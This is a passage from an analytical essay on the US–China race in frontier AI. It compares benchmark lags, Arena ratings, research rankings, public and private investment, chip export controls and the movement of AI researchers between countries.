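| Chinese model | Released | Score | Months since the latest US record it beat | Months since a US model first scored as high |
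|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January | 148.2 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | March | 149.4 | 9.7 | 7.8 |
| GLM-5.1 (Zhipu) | April | 150.9 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | April | 151.0 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | May | 153.6 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July | 157.3 | 5.3 | 4.4 |

The averages are 6.8 and 5.5 months. The first is probably the one to compare with Epoch AI's older average of seven months, because the method behind it also reproduces the older minimum of four months. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, came 4.3 months after the record it beat, but only five weeks after OpenAI released a better model. So the average lag hardly changed between 2023–2025 and the first eight months of 2026, although it shortened during those eight months.

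Differences of a month or two mean little. Most scores have a margin of error of about two points either way, and the top American score has been rising by 14 points a year, so two points equal almost two months of progress. The lags are also measured on the day a model is released, when they are shortest. The day before Kimi K3 came out, the most recent American record that any Chinese model had beaten was almost eight months old.

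The size of the gap between models also depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points. It says 8 points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Europe is much further behind. The best EU model in the September data, Mistral Medium 3.5 from France, scored 142.5 in April 2026, about 16 months after OpenAI had passed that score. Britain's position depends almost entirely on whether Google DeepMind's models count as British. If they do, the best British model by September scored 157.1, level with China's best. Without them, the best British model in the table seems to be Stable Beluga 2, which the London company Stability AI released in 2023 and which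 scored 116.8. Epoch AI used to list Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro under both countries, but a 2026 version of its data lists it under the United States alone, which removed Britain's share of the frontier.

Research rankings predict India's position in AI less well than Britain's. ASPI places India among the top five countries in 56 technologies, and ahead of the United States in 16, yet no Indian developer appears in Epoch AI's September table. The two leading contenders, the United States and China, top the research rankings, but they also top a list of the largest economies, and the research rankings put them in the wrong order.

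Stanford HAI's count of notable models puts the countries in the right order, but it measures breadth and gives little indication of how far apart the best models are. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American champions with dozens of strong Chinese developers. Epoch AI's data partly support this, since three different companies set the six Chinese records of 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic set all four American ones up to September. Having many strong developers makes China less likely to drop out of the race, but it improves China's chance of being first only if at least one of them can reach the front.

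### From July to December 2026

The evidence was mixed on whether Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, had erased the US lead in AI, as Axios claimed a day later in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. On Epoch AI's scale, however, it scored slightly below Opus 4.8 and five points below Fable 5. The independent score is the better guide because a company can choose which benchmarks to publish. *on kimi k3 its capabilities and related discontents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that Kimi K3's preliminary score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, so by that measure it was about as good as a forecaster should have expected.

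Government tests of hacking ability gave different results for different tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that recent open-weight models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). Those figures come from 70 tests of narrow skills, and the gap was somewhat longer on tasks with many steps. In a British and American study, China's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

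By December, the general rankings looked much worse for China. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports the 8 December ranking by Artificial Analysis, another organisation that combines benchmarks into one score. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January, the gap had been 4 points.

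The gap's rise from 4 to 18 points exaggerates the change, because Artificial Analysis revised its index in the meantime. Non-public questions now carry 60 percent of the weight, and complex tasks for AI agents carry 55 percent (a question can belong to both groups). But Huxiu also reports that the gap widened from 12 to 18 points in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 and the best Chinese score by 1. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), published on 4 December, still put the Kimi model 11 to 12 points behind, which fits the scores before the American rise.

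In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put China's possible lag at up to nine months. He blamed export controls, the state of Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Six to nine months seems a reasonable estimate of the lag at the end of 2026. The gap narrowed until July and widened in the autumn, but three or four releases on either side could explain both changes.

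The autumn figures are also consistent with the hacking tests. Chinese models come closest on short, public benchmarks and fall further behind on private questions and long tasks, as we would expect if their developers had partly tuned them to the public tests. The long tasks matter more in a race to transformative AI, because a system that changes an economy has to finish work that takes people days or months.

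### The "effectively closed" gap

Stanford HAI wrote in its *AI Index Report 2026* that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". It based this on Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. In March 2026, the best American model had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7 percent.

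The percentage has no real meaning, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent although nobody had changed a single vote. What matters is the difference in points, which gives the chance that a voter prefers the leader:

P(leader preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 0.56

If the models were equally good, the figure would be 0.50. Most people would hardly notice which of the two they were using in everyday conversation, so "effectively closed" is a fair description of the gap there. The models could still differ on difficult work, because two models that both answer a simple question well will split the votes whatever else they can do. In early March 2026, the best American model was 10 points ahead of the best Chinese one on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is almost nine months of progress at the usual rate.

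Other percentages need the same caution. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of a 6 percent gap in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent. Calculated the same way, the gap on Artificial Analysis's index in December was 28 percent (18 points out of 65). Most of the difference between 3 and 28 percent probably comes from the choice of test, although China also lost ground in the autumn.

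### What paper counts leave out

American companies have become secretive about how they train their best models. Epoch AI lists the computing power used for many models, but its entry for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 is "Unknown". For DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2 Thinking and several of Alibaba's Qwen models, it gives a figure that it considers likely or certain. The Chinese developers had published more, so a count of papers will tend to favour them. Even so, ASPI found in its 2019–2023 data that Google, Microsoft, Meta and IBM had leading or strong positions in AI and computing research.

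In ASPI's count, China publishes more than three times as much high-impact machine learning research as any other country. For the United States to be level, its companies would have to be withholding more than twice as much such research as all American institutions publish. That seems like a lot if we count papers, but it is less implausible if we measure research by its usefulness for frontier models, because one unpublished training method may be more useful to a developer than a thousand papers on medical image recognition. ASPI's count does not reflect such differences, because it gives all high-impact papers in a technology the same weight.

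Research rankings leave out practical experience as well as secret AI research. ASPI found a high risk of a Chinese monopoly in aircraft engine research, yet China's own airliner, the C919, entered service in 2023 with engines from CFM, a joint venture of an American and a French company. Casting turbine blades that survive thousands of hours of extreme heat takes practical experience that papers don't record, as do making chips and keeping tens of thousands of them working together to train a frontier model.

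ASPI acknowledges that high-impact research alone doesn't give a full picture of a country's present competitiveness, and that its tracker measures research effort rather than the current level of a technology. It treats the ranking as a leading indicator of a country's future capability. If so, comparing research from 2021–2025 with the models of 2026 is not a fair test of the ranking. ASPI also wants Western governments to spend more on research, which gives it a reason to stress China's lead.

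### A twenty-year lag

It is fairer to compare today's AI models with older research rankings. The United States led in 60 of 64 technologies in 2003–2007, about twenty years before its present lead in frontier models. If research leadership takes that long to produce leading models, the older ranking matches the current leader. Such a delay is plausible because students who trained in strong American departments in 2005 are now senior researchers and company founders, and the institutions around them took just as long to grow.

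China already led in research on 52 of 64 technologies in 2018–2022, whose midpoint is six years before 2026. Assuming a six-year delay between research and the strongest models therefore wrongly predicts that China has the strongest models today, as does assuming no delay. A supporter of the enabling-fields argument has to assume a delay of considerably more than six years. Pugliese and colleagues found the strongest links at a delay of roughly twenty years, but those links were between patents and later strengths, not between science and technology.

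Matching an old research ranking to today's strongest AI models proves little if the delay between them was chosen to fit. With only one outcome to match, almost any indicator in which the United States once led and has since fallen behind would fit as well, including steel production, given a long enough delay. In 2005 the United States also had the largest economy, the best-known universities and the most venture capital, so the old ranking adds nothing to these simpler predictors.

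Second place offers a better test. In the mid-2000s, the countries of the EU together published far more highly cited research than China, which led in only three of ASPI's 64 technologies. If research strength takes twenty years to produce strength in AI, Europe should now be second in AI and China third. But China is months behind the United States, and the EU's best model was well over a year behind. No single delay fits all three, because the old ranking puts second and third place in the wrong order and the current ranking does the same with first and second.

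One way to rescue the argument is to treat research as a stock that builds up and gradually loses value. Economists often assume that corporate research loses about 15 percent of its value each year. At that rate, work from 2005 would retain only about 4 percent of its value after 20 years (0.85²⁰), and the stock would favour China almost as much as the current rankings do. Basic research probably loses value more slowly. At 3 percent a year, 54 percent would be left, and the American lead of the 2000s would still count for a lot. But the EU's research from those years would keep its value too, so China's large lead over Europe would still be hard to explain.

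The prediction also depends on the length of the delay. China's research lead of 2019–2023 would show up in the strongest models around 2031 with a ten-year delay, or around 2041 with a twenty-year delay. If transformative AI arrives before that lead shows up, the United States would be more likely to reach it first under this argument.

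## Public money, private money and computing power

China ranks ahead of the United States in research, but the United States ranks ahead in investment and has the better top models. Nearly all of that investment is private, and companies working alone made 91.6 percent of the notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025. The enabling-fields argument is about national investment, so it matters whether the money is public or private.

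### Who pays in the United States

The US government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI grants and contracts from 2013 to 2024, by Stanford HAI's count. The public total for 2024 was about $5.9 billion, made up of $5.05 billion in grants, $0.69 billion in contracts and $0.12 billion in more flexible agreements. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025.

In 2024, private investment was about 19 times the public figure. Private investment rose by 160.2 percent to $285.9 billion in 2025, so it must have been about $110 billion in 2024 (285.9 ÷ 2.602). Dividing the 2025 private figure by the 2024 public one gives a misleading ratio of 49 to 1, because private investment grew so fast in between.

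The two figures also measure different things. The private figure covers venture capital and similar investment in AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. The public figure covers awards that Stanford HAI could identify as AI-related in public records, so it leaves out classified contracts and probably most subsidies for chip factories. Neither includes what large companies spend on AI out of their own profits.

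The largest sum is the capital spending of four technology companies. For 2026, Amazon planned about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026). Together that is up to $740 billion, or about 125 times what the US government spent on AI in 2024. Some of it pays for Amazon's warehouses and for data centres abroad. Adding it to private investment would also count some money twice, because AI companies use their investors' money to rent the data centres that these four build.

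Little of the public money could have paid for a frontier model. The health department and the National Science Foundation each provide about 40 percent of the grants, mostly to researchers outside the large AI companies. The Defense Department paid for 74 percent of the contracts and flexible agreements in 2024, or only about $600 million.

### What China spends

According to Stanford HAI, American private investment in AI in 2025 was 23 times China's $12.4 billion. For generative AI alone, it was 111 times China's ($163.6 billion against $1.48 billion). Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so these figures must miss most of what Chinese developers spend. Alibaba, for example, funds its models from its other businesses rather than from outside investors.

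The count also leaves out government guidance funds, state-backed investment funds that steer capital to industries the government has chosen. A government agency typically manages the fund and can veto its investments. Tax revenue and land sales supply part of the capital, and state-owned companies and banks supply much of the rest. Most of the money passes through other funds before it reaches a company.

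In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) traced Chinese government investment through up to four layers of funds. They found 1,863 government funds with a total of $912 billion across all industries by mid-2023. AI companies received $184 billion from 2000 to 2023, but this number is loose because Beraja and colleagues identified AI companies by searching business registrations for keywords such as "big data", "robotics" and "automation". The search matched 1.4 million companies, very few of which could be training large models.

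It is also unclear how much of the $912 billion the funds had spent, because Beraja and colleagues describe it in one place as money invested and in another as the funds' total capital. Larger figures are usually targets. *Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* gives a target of 10.18 trillion yuan ($1.52 trillion) for the funds that existed at the end of 2021. Wang, in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, puts commitments at 6.44 trillion yuan ($895 billion) by the end of 2024, excluding infrastructure partnerships, against a target of 10.39 trillion. In March 2025, China announced a national venture fund that Stanford HAI lists at $138 billion. The state is to contribute 100 billion yuan, a tenth of the target, and other investors are supposed to provide the rest, according to Yicai Global's *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to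 Back Hard Technology*.

If the funds invested nearly all of the $184 billion in the ten years to 2023, they invested about $18 billion a year. Adding that to the $12.4 billion of private investment gives about $31 billion, which cuts the American lead from 23 to 1 to about 9 to 1. This estimate of Chinese spending is rough. The keyword search inflates it, but it leaves out what companies invested from their own profits.

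Other estimates of Chinese AI investment are higher. Hu (2026), in *Chinese AI Draws More Funding in Six Months Than All of 2025*, reports that Chinese AI companies raised over 300 billion yuan ($44.7 billion) in the first half of 2026. The Beijing government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) is consistent with this, as it puts the city's 95 billion yuan at just over 30 percent of the national total. At that pace, Chinese companies would raise almost a third as much in 2026 as American companies raised in 2025, though American investment has probably grown since then too.

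### How DeepSeek paid for its models

The state doesn't seem to have paid for DeepSeek's R1, the best-known Chinese model. Fortune (2026) reports that Liang Wenfeng founded the company in 2023 and that his hedge fund, High-Flyer, owned it. DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026, so its earlier spending probably isn't included in the $12.4 billion or in the guidance funds' accounts.

*DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, May 2026) reported that the government's main chip fund was leading DeepSeek's first funding round. The final list of investors was different. According to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026), the company raised more than 50 billion yuan, including 20 billion from Liang himself and 10 billion from the technology company Tencent. The state's AI fund put in 1 billion, or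 about 2 percent. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports, however, that the fund was the only outside investor to keep voting rights.

The state's share was much larger in the second round, in October. DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion), 27 percent of it state capital, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*. The investors included two state-owned telephone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, according to registration records cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The state became a major investor almost two years after R1 made the company famous. Its money may help pay for DeepSeek's next models, but a forecaster who followed state money in 2024 would have missed the company.

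### From money to chips

Developers spend much of their money on computing power. According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI chips had a total capacity equal to about 17 million Nvidia H100 processors at the end of 2025, and that capacity had been growing by a factor of 3.3 a year.

Nobody publishes a full count of computing power by country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists the large clusters they could find and estimates that the United States had about 75 percent of those clusters' computing power and China about 15 percent. The list covers perhaps a fifth of the world's capacity at most, and Chinese companies have reasons not to disclose their chips, so the Chinese share is uncertain. The paper also found that companies' share of the total rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025.

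Counting buildings is worse. Germany has 529 data centres and China 449, but nobody thinks that Germany has more computing power for AI.

Both leading countries depend on foreign suppliers, above all Taiwan's TSMC for chips and the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print them. Two South Korean firms and one American firm lead in the fast memory used with the chips. TSMC began production in the United States in 2025, but an interruption in Taiwan would still stop most of the world's supply. It would hurt the United States more than investment figures suggest, because the country could not buy the missing chips however much it spent.

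The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the Dutch government has withheld licences for ASML's most advanced machines. China's largest chip maker, SMIC, therefore has to work with older equipment. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended the American licensing system to most of the world. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, as Stanford HAI records, but kept the restrictions on China. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. He did not include Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell generation that followed the H200.

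The controls were still making chips much more expensive in China in late 2026. In October, a server with eight Blackwell B300 chips cost about 19 million yuan there, more than five times as much as in most countries, according to TMTPost. Some chips were evidently getting through. But if DeepSeek had spent its whole second funding round on these servers, it would have got about 44,000 chips, while a company paying a fifth of the price would have got about 220,000. Converting Chinese spending into dollars therefore overstates how much computing power it buys.

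DeepSeek spent 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, a yearly rate of about $2.8 billion. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on computing power in 2025.

China's advantage is electricity. The world's AI data centres could draw 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, almost as much as New York state uses at its peak. China's generating capacity has always exceeded its peak demand by at least 80 percent, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), while decades of underinvestment have left the American grid with little spare capacity.

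The price of power matters less than how soon a company can get it. An H100 chip uses 0.7 kilowatts, or about 1.75 with cooling and other equipment. Running it all year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $1,200, while the chip itself costs $25,000 or more. Free electricity would save a developer much less than the extra it pays for chips in China. A long wait for a grid connection is more serious, because the chips lose value while they sit unused. China can connect data centres quickly, but Wang reports that many of those it built after 2023 have stood idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, which suggests that something other than power is holding its developers back.

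### The case for the state

The figures so far understate governments' contribution because they begin in 2013, after public money had already paid for much of the groundwork. Canada's public research funders supported Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks in the 2000s, when few companies were interested in it. DARPA, the former ARPA, helped fund a Stanford project called Brook, which let programmers use graphics chips for general calculations. Its lead developer, Ian Buck, then joined Nvidia and led the work on CUDA, the software that made Nvidia's chips the standard for training AI.

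Taiwan's government provided about 48 percent of TSMC's starting capital in 1987, making it the largest founding investor in the chipmaker on which every frontier AI developer now depends. China has tried something similar with its chip fund, which raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024. The 2024 amount is close to the $52.7 billion that the US Congress approved for chips in 2022.

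Governments also buy AI. Beraja and colleagues put the Chinese government's purchases at $5.6 billion a year. American federal contracts for AI were worth about an eighth as much in 2024. Beraja and colleagues also cite their own earlier work, which found that the Chinese government's orders for facial recognition led to more innovation. But the facial recognition that police forces buy is a much narrower product than a frontier model.

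Both governments now want to do more. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which puts the Department of Energy in charge of using AI to speed up scientific discovery. The mission is mainly about applying AI to science. Its supporters compare it to the Manhattan Project, but only Congress can provide a budget of that size. AI is also a central theme of China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 (City News Service, *As China Maps the Future, AI Keeps Popping Up Everywhere*). Money seems to be following the plan. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, reports that Chinese investment in AI kept growing in the first seven months of 2026 while total investment fell.

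Export controls may be the most effective thing any government has done to affect the race, but a measure of state spending would miss them because they hardly appear in a budget.

All this is strong evidence that states matter, but weaker evidence that the state that spends more will be first. Beraja and colleagues cite an estimate that China's government spent up to $10 billion on AI research in 2018. Stanford HAI's figures for the United States imply about $0.5 billion in the same year. The methods are too different for an exact ratio, but China was probably well ahead in public spending, and five years later the best models were American. Hardly any of the spending described here went to genetics or neuroscience, and only the chip money has a clear connection to nanotechnology.

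State money can also replace private money without adding to it. Government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to Lazarus. Yet the total value of deals fell from $23.3 billion in 2021 to about $10–11 billion a year from 2024. State money was partly replacing money from other investors. Wang explains that American restrictions and China's own campaign against its technology companies had driven them away.

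Wang also describes how the funds work against long-term research. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave, so money officially meant to be invested for 15 to 20 years ends up in short projects. Many investors back the same fashionable ideas, and by mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, many of them nearly identical. Wang argues that this wasteful investment still builds industries, because competition cuts prices and the surviving companies can sell abroad, as happened with electric cars. As with batteries, China could gain a lot this way without being first.

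### A test in Abu Dhabi

The United Arab Emirates is a fairly clean test of what public money can do by itself, because it had plenty of money and almost no AI industry. Its government-funded Technology Innovation Institute built the Falcon models, according to *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (2025). The largest, Falcon 180B, came out in September 2023 and was one of the best models that anyone could download.

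It wasn't a frontier model. A standard estimate of the computing power needed to train a language model is

6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

where parameters are the values that training adjusts and tokens are pieces of text. Falcon had 180 billion parameters and trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, is about 2.1 × 10²⁵. So the Emirates used less than a fifth of the computing power of an older American model, and rented it from Amazon.

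Falcon shows that a new state laboratory can get fairly close to a frontier model in a few years. It doesn't prove that a state can't buy one, because the government could have afforded to spend more. But the institute's later Falcon models were much smaller, and Abu Dhabi invested more elsewhere. MGX, an investment company backed by the emirate's government, joined OpenAI's Stargate project in 2025 to build data centres in the United States. Gulf public money therefore helps to pay for America's lead, and some of the money counted as private investment in American AI comes from foreign states.

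Europe and Central Asia had 44 state-backed AI supercomputers in 2025, slightly more than North America's 41, but Europe produced two notable models that year, compared with 50 in the United States. The supercomputer count doesn't reflect the size of the machines, but Europe clearly lacks something other than public supercomputers.

### Whether investment comes before the lead

Private investment may be high in the United States because American companies were already ahead. Investors prefer companies that look likely to win, so a forecaster who uses private investment as a predictor may only be measuring past success.

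Much of the American money arrived late. Private investors put $757.3 billion into American AI companies from 2013 to 2025, 38 percent of it in 2025, when the United States had already led at the frontier since 2023. By the end of 2024, American companies had received $471 billion and Chinese companies $119 billion, a ratio of only 4 to 1. The ratio of 23 to 1 is for 2025 alone, an exceptional year, so it can't explain a lead that already existed.

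Some investors did invest early. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, before its best-known successes, and Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, before GPT-3. These deals were small by today's standards, so they are hard to find in national totals. They suggest that a country benefits from many rich investors willing to back strange ideas, even if the amount they invest in any given year predicts little.

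Beraja and colleagues found that private funds in China chose AI companies that had already produced three times as much software as those chosen by government funds, as we would expect if private money follows success. The companies with government money then grew faster, by around 500 percent, though from a lower base. Of the companies that received both kinds of money, 71 percent got the state's first. Private investors may have treated the state's choice as a sign of official favour, or both may have noticed the same promising companies, with the state investing sooner. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* adds that it remains unclear whether the innovation was worth the cost.

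Investment probably both drives AI progress and follows from it. A company with a good model attracts money, buys chips with it and trains a better model. If so, investment predicts reasonably well who will keep the lead, but poorly who will take it.

A simple calculation shows how much of a lead the money should have bought. Suppose that only computing power matters and that each country's supply grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, like the world's. A country with a fraction 1/r of the leader's computing power then has what the leader had some time ago:

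lag in years = ln(r) ÷ ln(3.3)

| Measure | United States to China | Lag it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment, 2025 | 23 to 1 | 32 months |
| The same, with guidance funds added | 9 to 1 | 22 months |
| Computing power in known large clusters | 5 to 1 | 16 months |
| Private investment, 2013–2024 | 4 to 1 | 14 months |

The actual lag has averaged about seven months, which would correspond to a ratio of only 2 to 1. Every measure in the table puts the right country first but exaggerates its lead. This is more puzzling because China pays high prices for chips, so its money buys less computing power than the ratios imply.

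Several things could explain the difference. Chinese developers can read published research and train on the outputs of American models, so they don't have to pay to repeat every discovery. American companies also use many of their chips to serve customers, which does little to improve the next model. And it takes a year or more to turn an investment into a working data centre, so much of the money invested in 2025 had not yet affected the models of 2026.

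The last explanation can be tested. If money determines the lead after a delay, the gap should grow well beyond seven months in 2027 and 2028, as the data centres from the 2025 and 2026 budgets open. The widening in the autumn of 2026 could be the start of this, but it has been too brief to tell. If the gap stays the same despite such a difference in spending, having more capital probably does not decide which of the two countries leads.

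## Researchers, institutions and knowledge that crosses borders

Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones with far less money, partly because researchers and their ideas cross borders. This counts against the third premise of the enabling-fields argument, that a lead stays long enough to matter in the country that paid for it. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, is the best test of the premise because every frontier model relies on it and we know who funded much of the early work.

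### Where deep learning came from

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton moved from the United States to the University of Toronto in 1987. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) quotes him as saying he came partly because it had offered him a fellowship. Canadian governments and private donors fund CIFAR. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) describes how CIFAR and a federal research council supported his work on neural networks when most of the field doubted it.

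In 2004, CIFAR launched a programme under Hinton to find out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways. This is about the closest example in the history of AI to what the enabling-fields argument describes, since the programme joined neuroscience to AI research and its members went on to develop much of deep learning. But neural networks succeeded mostly because of better training methods, more data and faster chips. The programme Canada supported also had early members in the United States, including Yann LeCun in New York and Andrew Ng at Stanford.

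In 2012, Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and founded a company. Google, an American company, bought it in March 2013, within months of the contest. According to the University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013), both students were moving to Google, while Hinton would divide his time between Toronto and California. Canadian funders had supported Hinton for 25 years before the sale.

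Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI. Ruslan Salakhutdinov, another of Hinton's students, became Apple's director of AI research and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, according to the University of Toronto's *Six degrees of separation*. One of his doctoral students there was Yang Zhilin, who returned to China and founded Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models. Canadian research money therefore helped train people behind leading laboratories in the United States and China. Canada produced one notable model in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count, but it kept a strong research community, with more AI authors and inventors per head than the United States.

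DeepMind's origins were just as mixed. Its co-founder Shane Legg, a New Zealander, took his doctorate in Switzerland, and its early investors included the Americans Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, according to City AM's *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal*. USI's *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014) cites analysts who thought that Google had offered better terms than Facebook, which also wanted the company. Google, which is based in California, took control of DeepMind but kept the laboratory and its jobs in London.

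Google researchers introduced the transformer in a 2017 paper. A transformer is a neural network that learns which parts of a text are relevant to which others, and nearly every language model now uses one. Six of the paper's eight authors came from outside the United States: two from India and one each from Britain, Canada, Poland and Ukraine. They trained their best translation model in three and a half days on eight graphics processors, hardware that many universities could have afforded. OpenAI used the published design for its first GPT model the next year. All eight authors eventually left Google, although one came back.

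Knowledge also moved out of China. He Kaiming and colleagues at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing developed ResNet, a way to train much deeper neural networks. Nearly all generative AI models still use it. *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the ResNet paper is the most cited of this century and that He now works at MIT and Google DeepMind. Chinese universities and an American company can both claim some credit for ResNet.

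In all these cases, the country that paid for the training or the early research had to share the benefit, and the United States usually gained the most. The third premise fails for Canada and partly fails for Britain. It holds up better for the United States, which seems to have attracted other countries' leads more often than it lost its own.

### Where leading AI researchers work

To find out whether the United States still attracts these people, researchers have traced the careers of authors at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. The think tank MacroPolo did this for the 2019 and 2022 conferences, and *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) covers the second. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang did the same for 2025 in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. The table gives percentages of the authors they traced.

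| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29 | 47 | 57 |
| Working in China | 11 | 28 | 41 |
| Working in the United States | 59 | 42 | 34 |

China overtook the United States as a workplace for elite AI researchers between 2022 and 2025. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) provides the workplace figures for the first two years. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) provides those for 2025 and gives slightly different shares for 2022 (46 percent in the United States and 27 percent in China).

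The 2019 study traced only 675 researchers, while the 2025 study traced 10,280 of 25,677 authors. The 2025 study used career histories that authors had entered themselves on the conference's submission website, so if people in one country filled in theirs more carefully, that country's share will be too high. The Economist's separate analysis, which 凤凰网 cites, found that 51 percent of the 2025 authors had started out in China. An error of several points is therefore possible, but it wouldn't explain a rise from 11 to 41 percent.

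American institutions probably produced more NeurIPS papers even as their share of researchers fell, because the conference accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,823 in 2025. If each country's share of papers roughly matches its share of researchers, American institutions went from about 840 papers to 2,000, and Chinese ones from about 160 to 2,400.

China and the United States also find their researchers in very different ways. In the 2025 sample, 57 percent of authors took their first degree in China. Of that group, 69 percent worked in China, compared with 57 percent of the equivalent group in 2022. Authors who both took their first degree and worked in China were therefore about 39 percent of the whole 2025 sample (0.57 × 0.69), or nearly all of the 41 percent who worked there. Only 13 percent of the sample took a first degree in the United States. Although 89 percent of them stayed, they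 were just a third of the researchers working there. The other two-thirds took their first degrees abroad.

Many researchers at American AI laboratories came from China. 凤凰网 reports that half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory were from China, according to a leaked list, and that 15 percent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university. China's spending on education therefore helps American companies build the models that Chinese companies are trying to catch up with.

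Counts of conference authors leave out secret work, as the research rankings do. Google was the largest employer of NeurIPS authors in 2022, while Peking University and Tsinghua University were the top two in 2025. Google may have lost ground, or some of its researchers may have stopped publishing and so dropped out of the sample. The 2025 figures therefore probably understate how many of the people who can build a frontier model work in the United States. MacroPolo also found that the United States was far ahead among the top 2 percent of researchers in 2022.

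### The stock of researchers and the flow

A country's stock of researchers is the number it has at a given time, and the flow is the number who arrive or leave over a period. A country can have the largest stock while its inflow dwindles, and this seems to be happening in the United States.

Stanford HAI counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, more than four times as many as in India, which ranks second in its data. But it reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, with an 80 percent drop in the last year. The accompanying chart shows that net flow, arrivals minus departures, fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025.

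Net flow can fall steeply when arrivals barely change. Suppose 1,000 researchers arrive in one year and 700 leave, for a net gain of 300. If 950 arrive and 920 leave a few years later, the net gain is 30, which is 90 percent lower even though arrivals fell by only 5 percent. So the headline figure may reflect more departures as well as fewer arrivals. The data also leave out talent in China, which makes them a poor guide to movement between the two main rivals.

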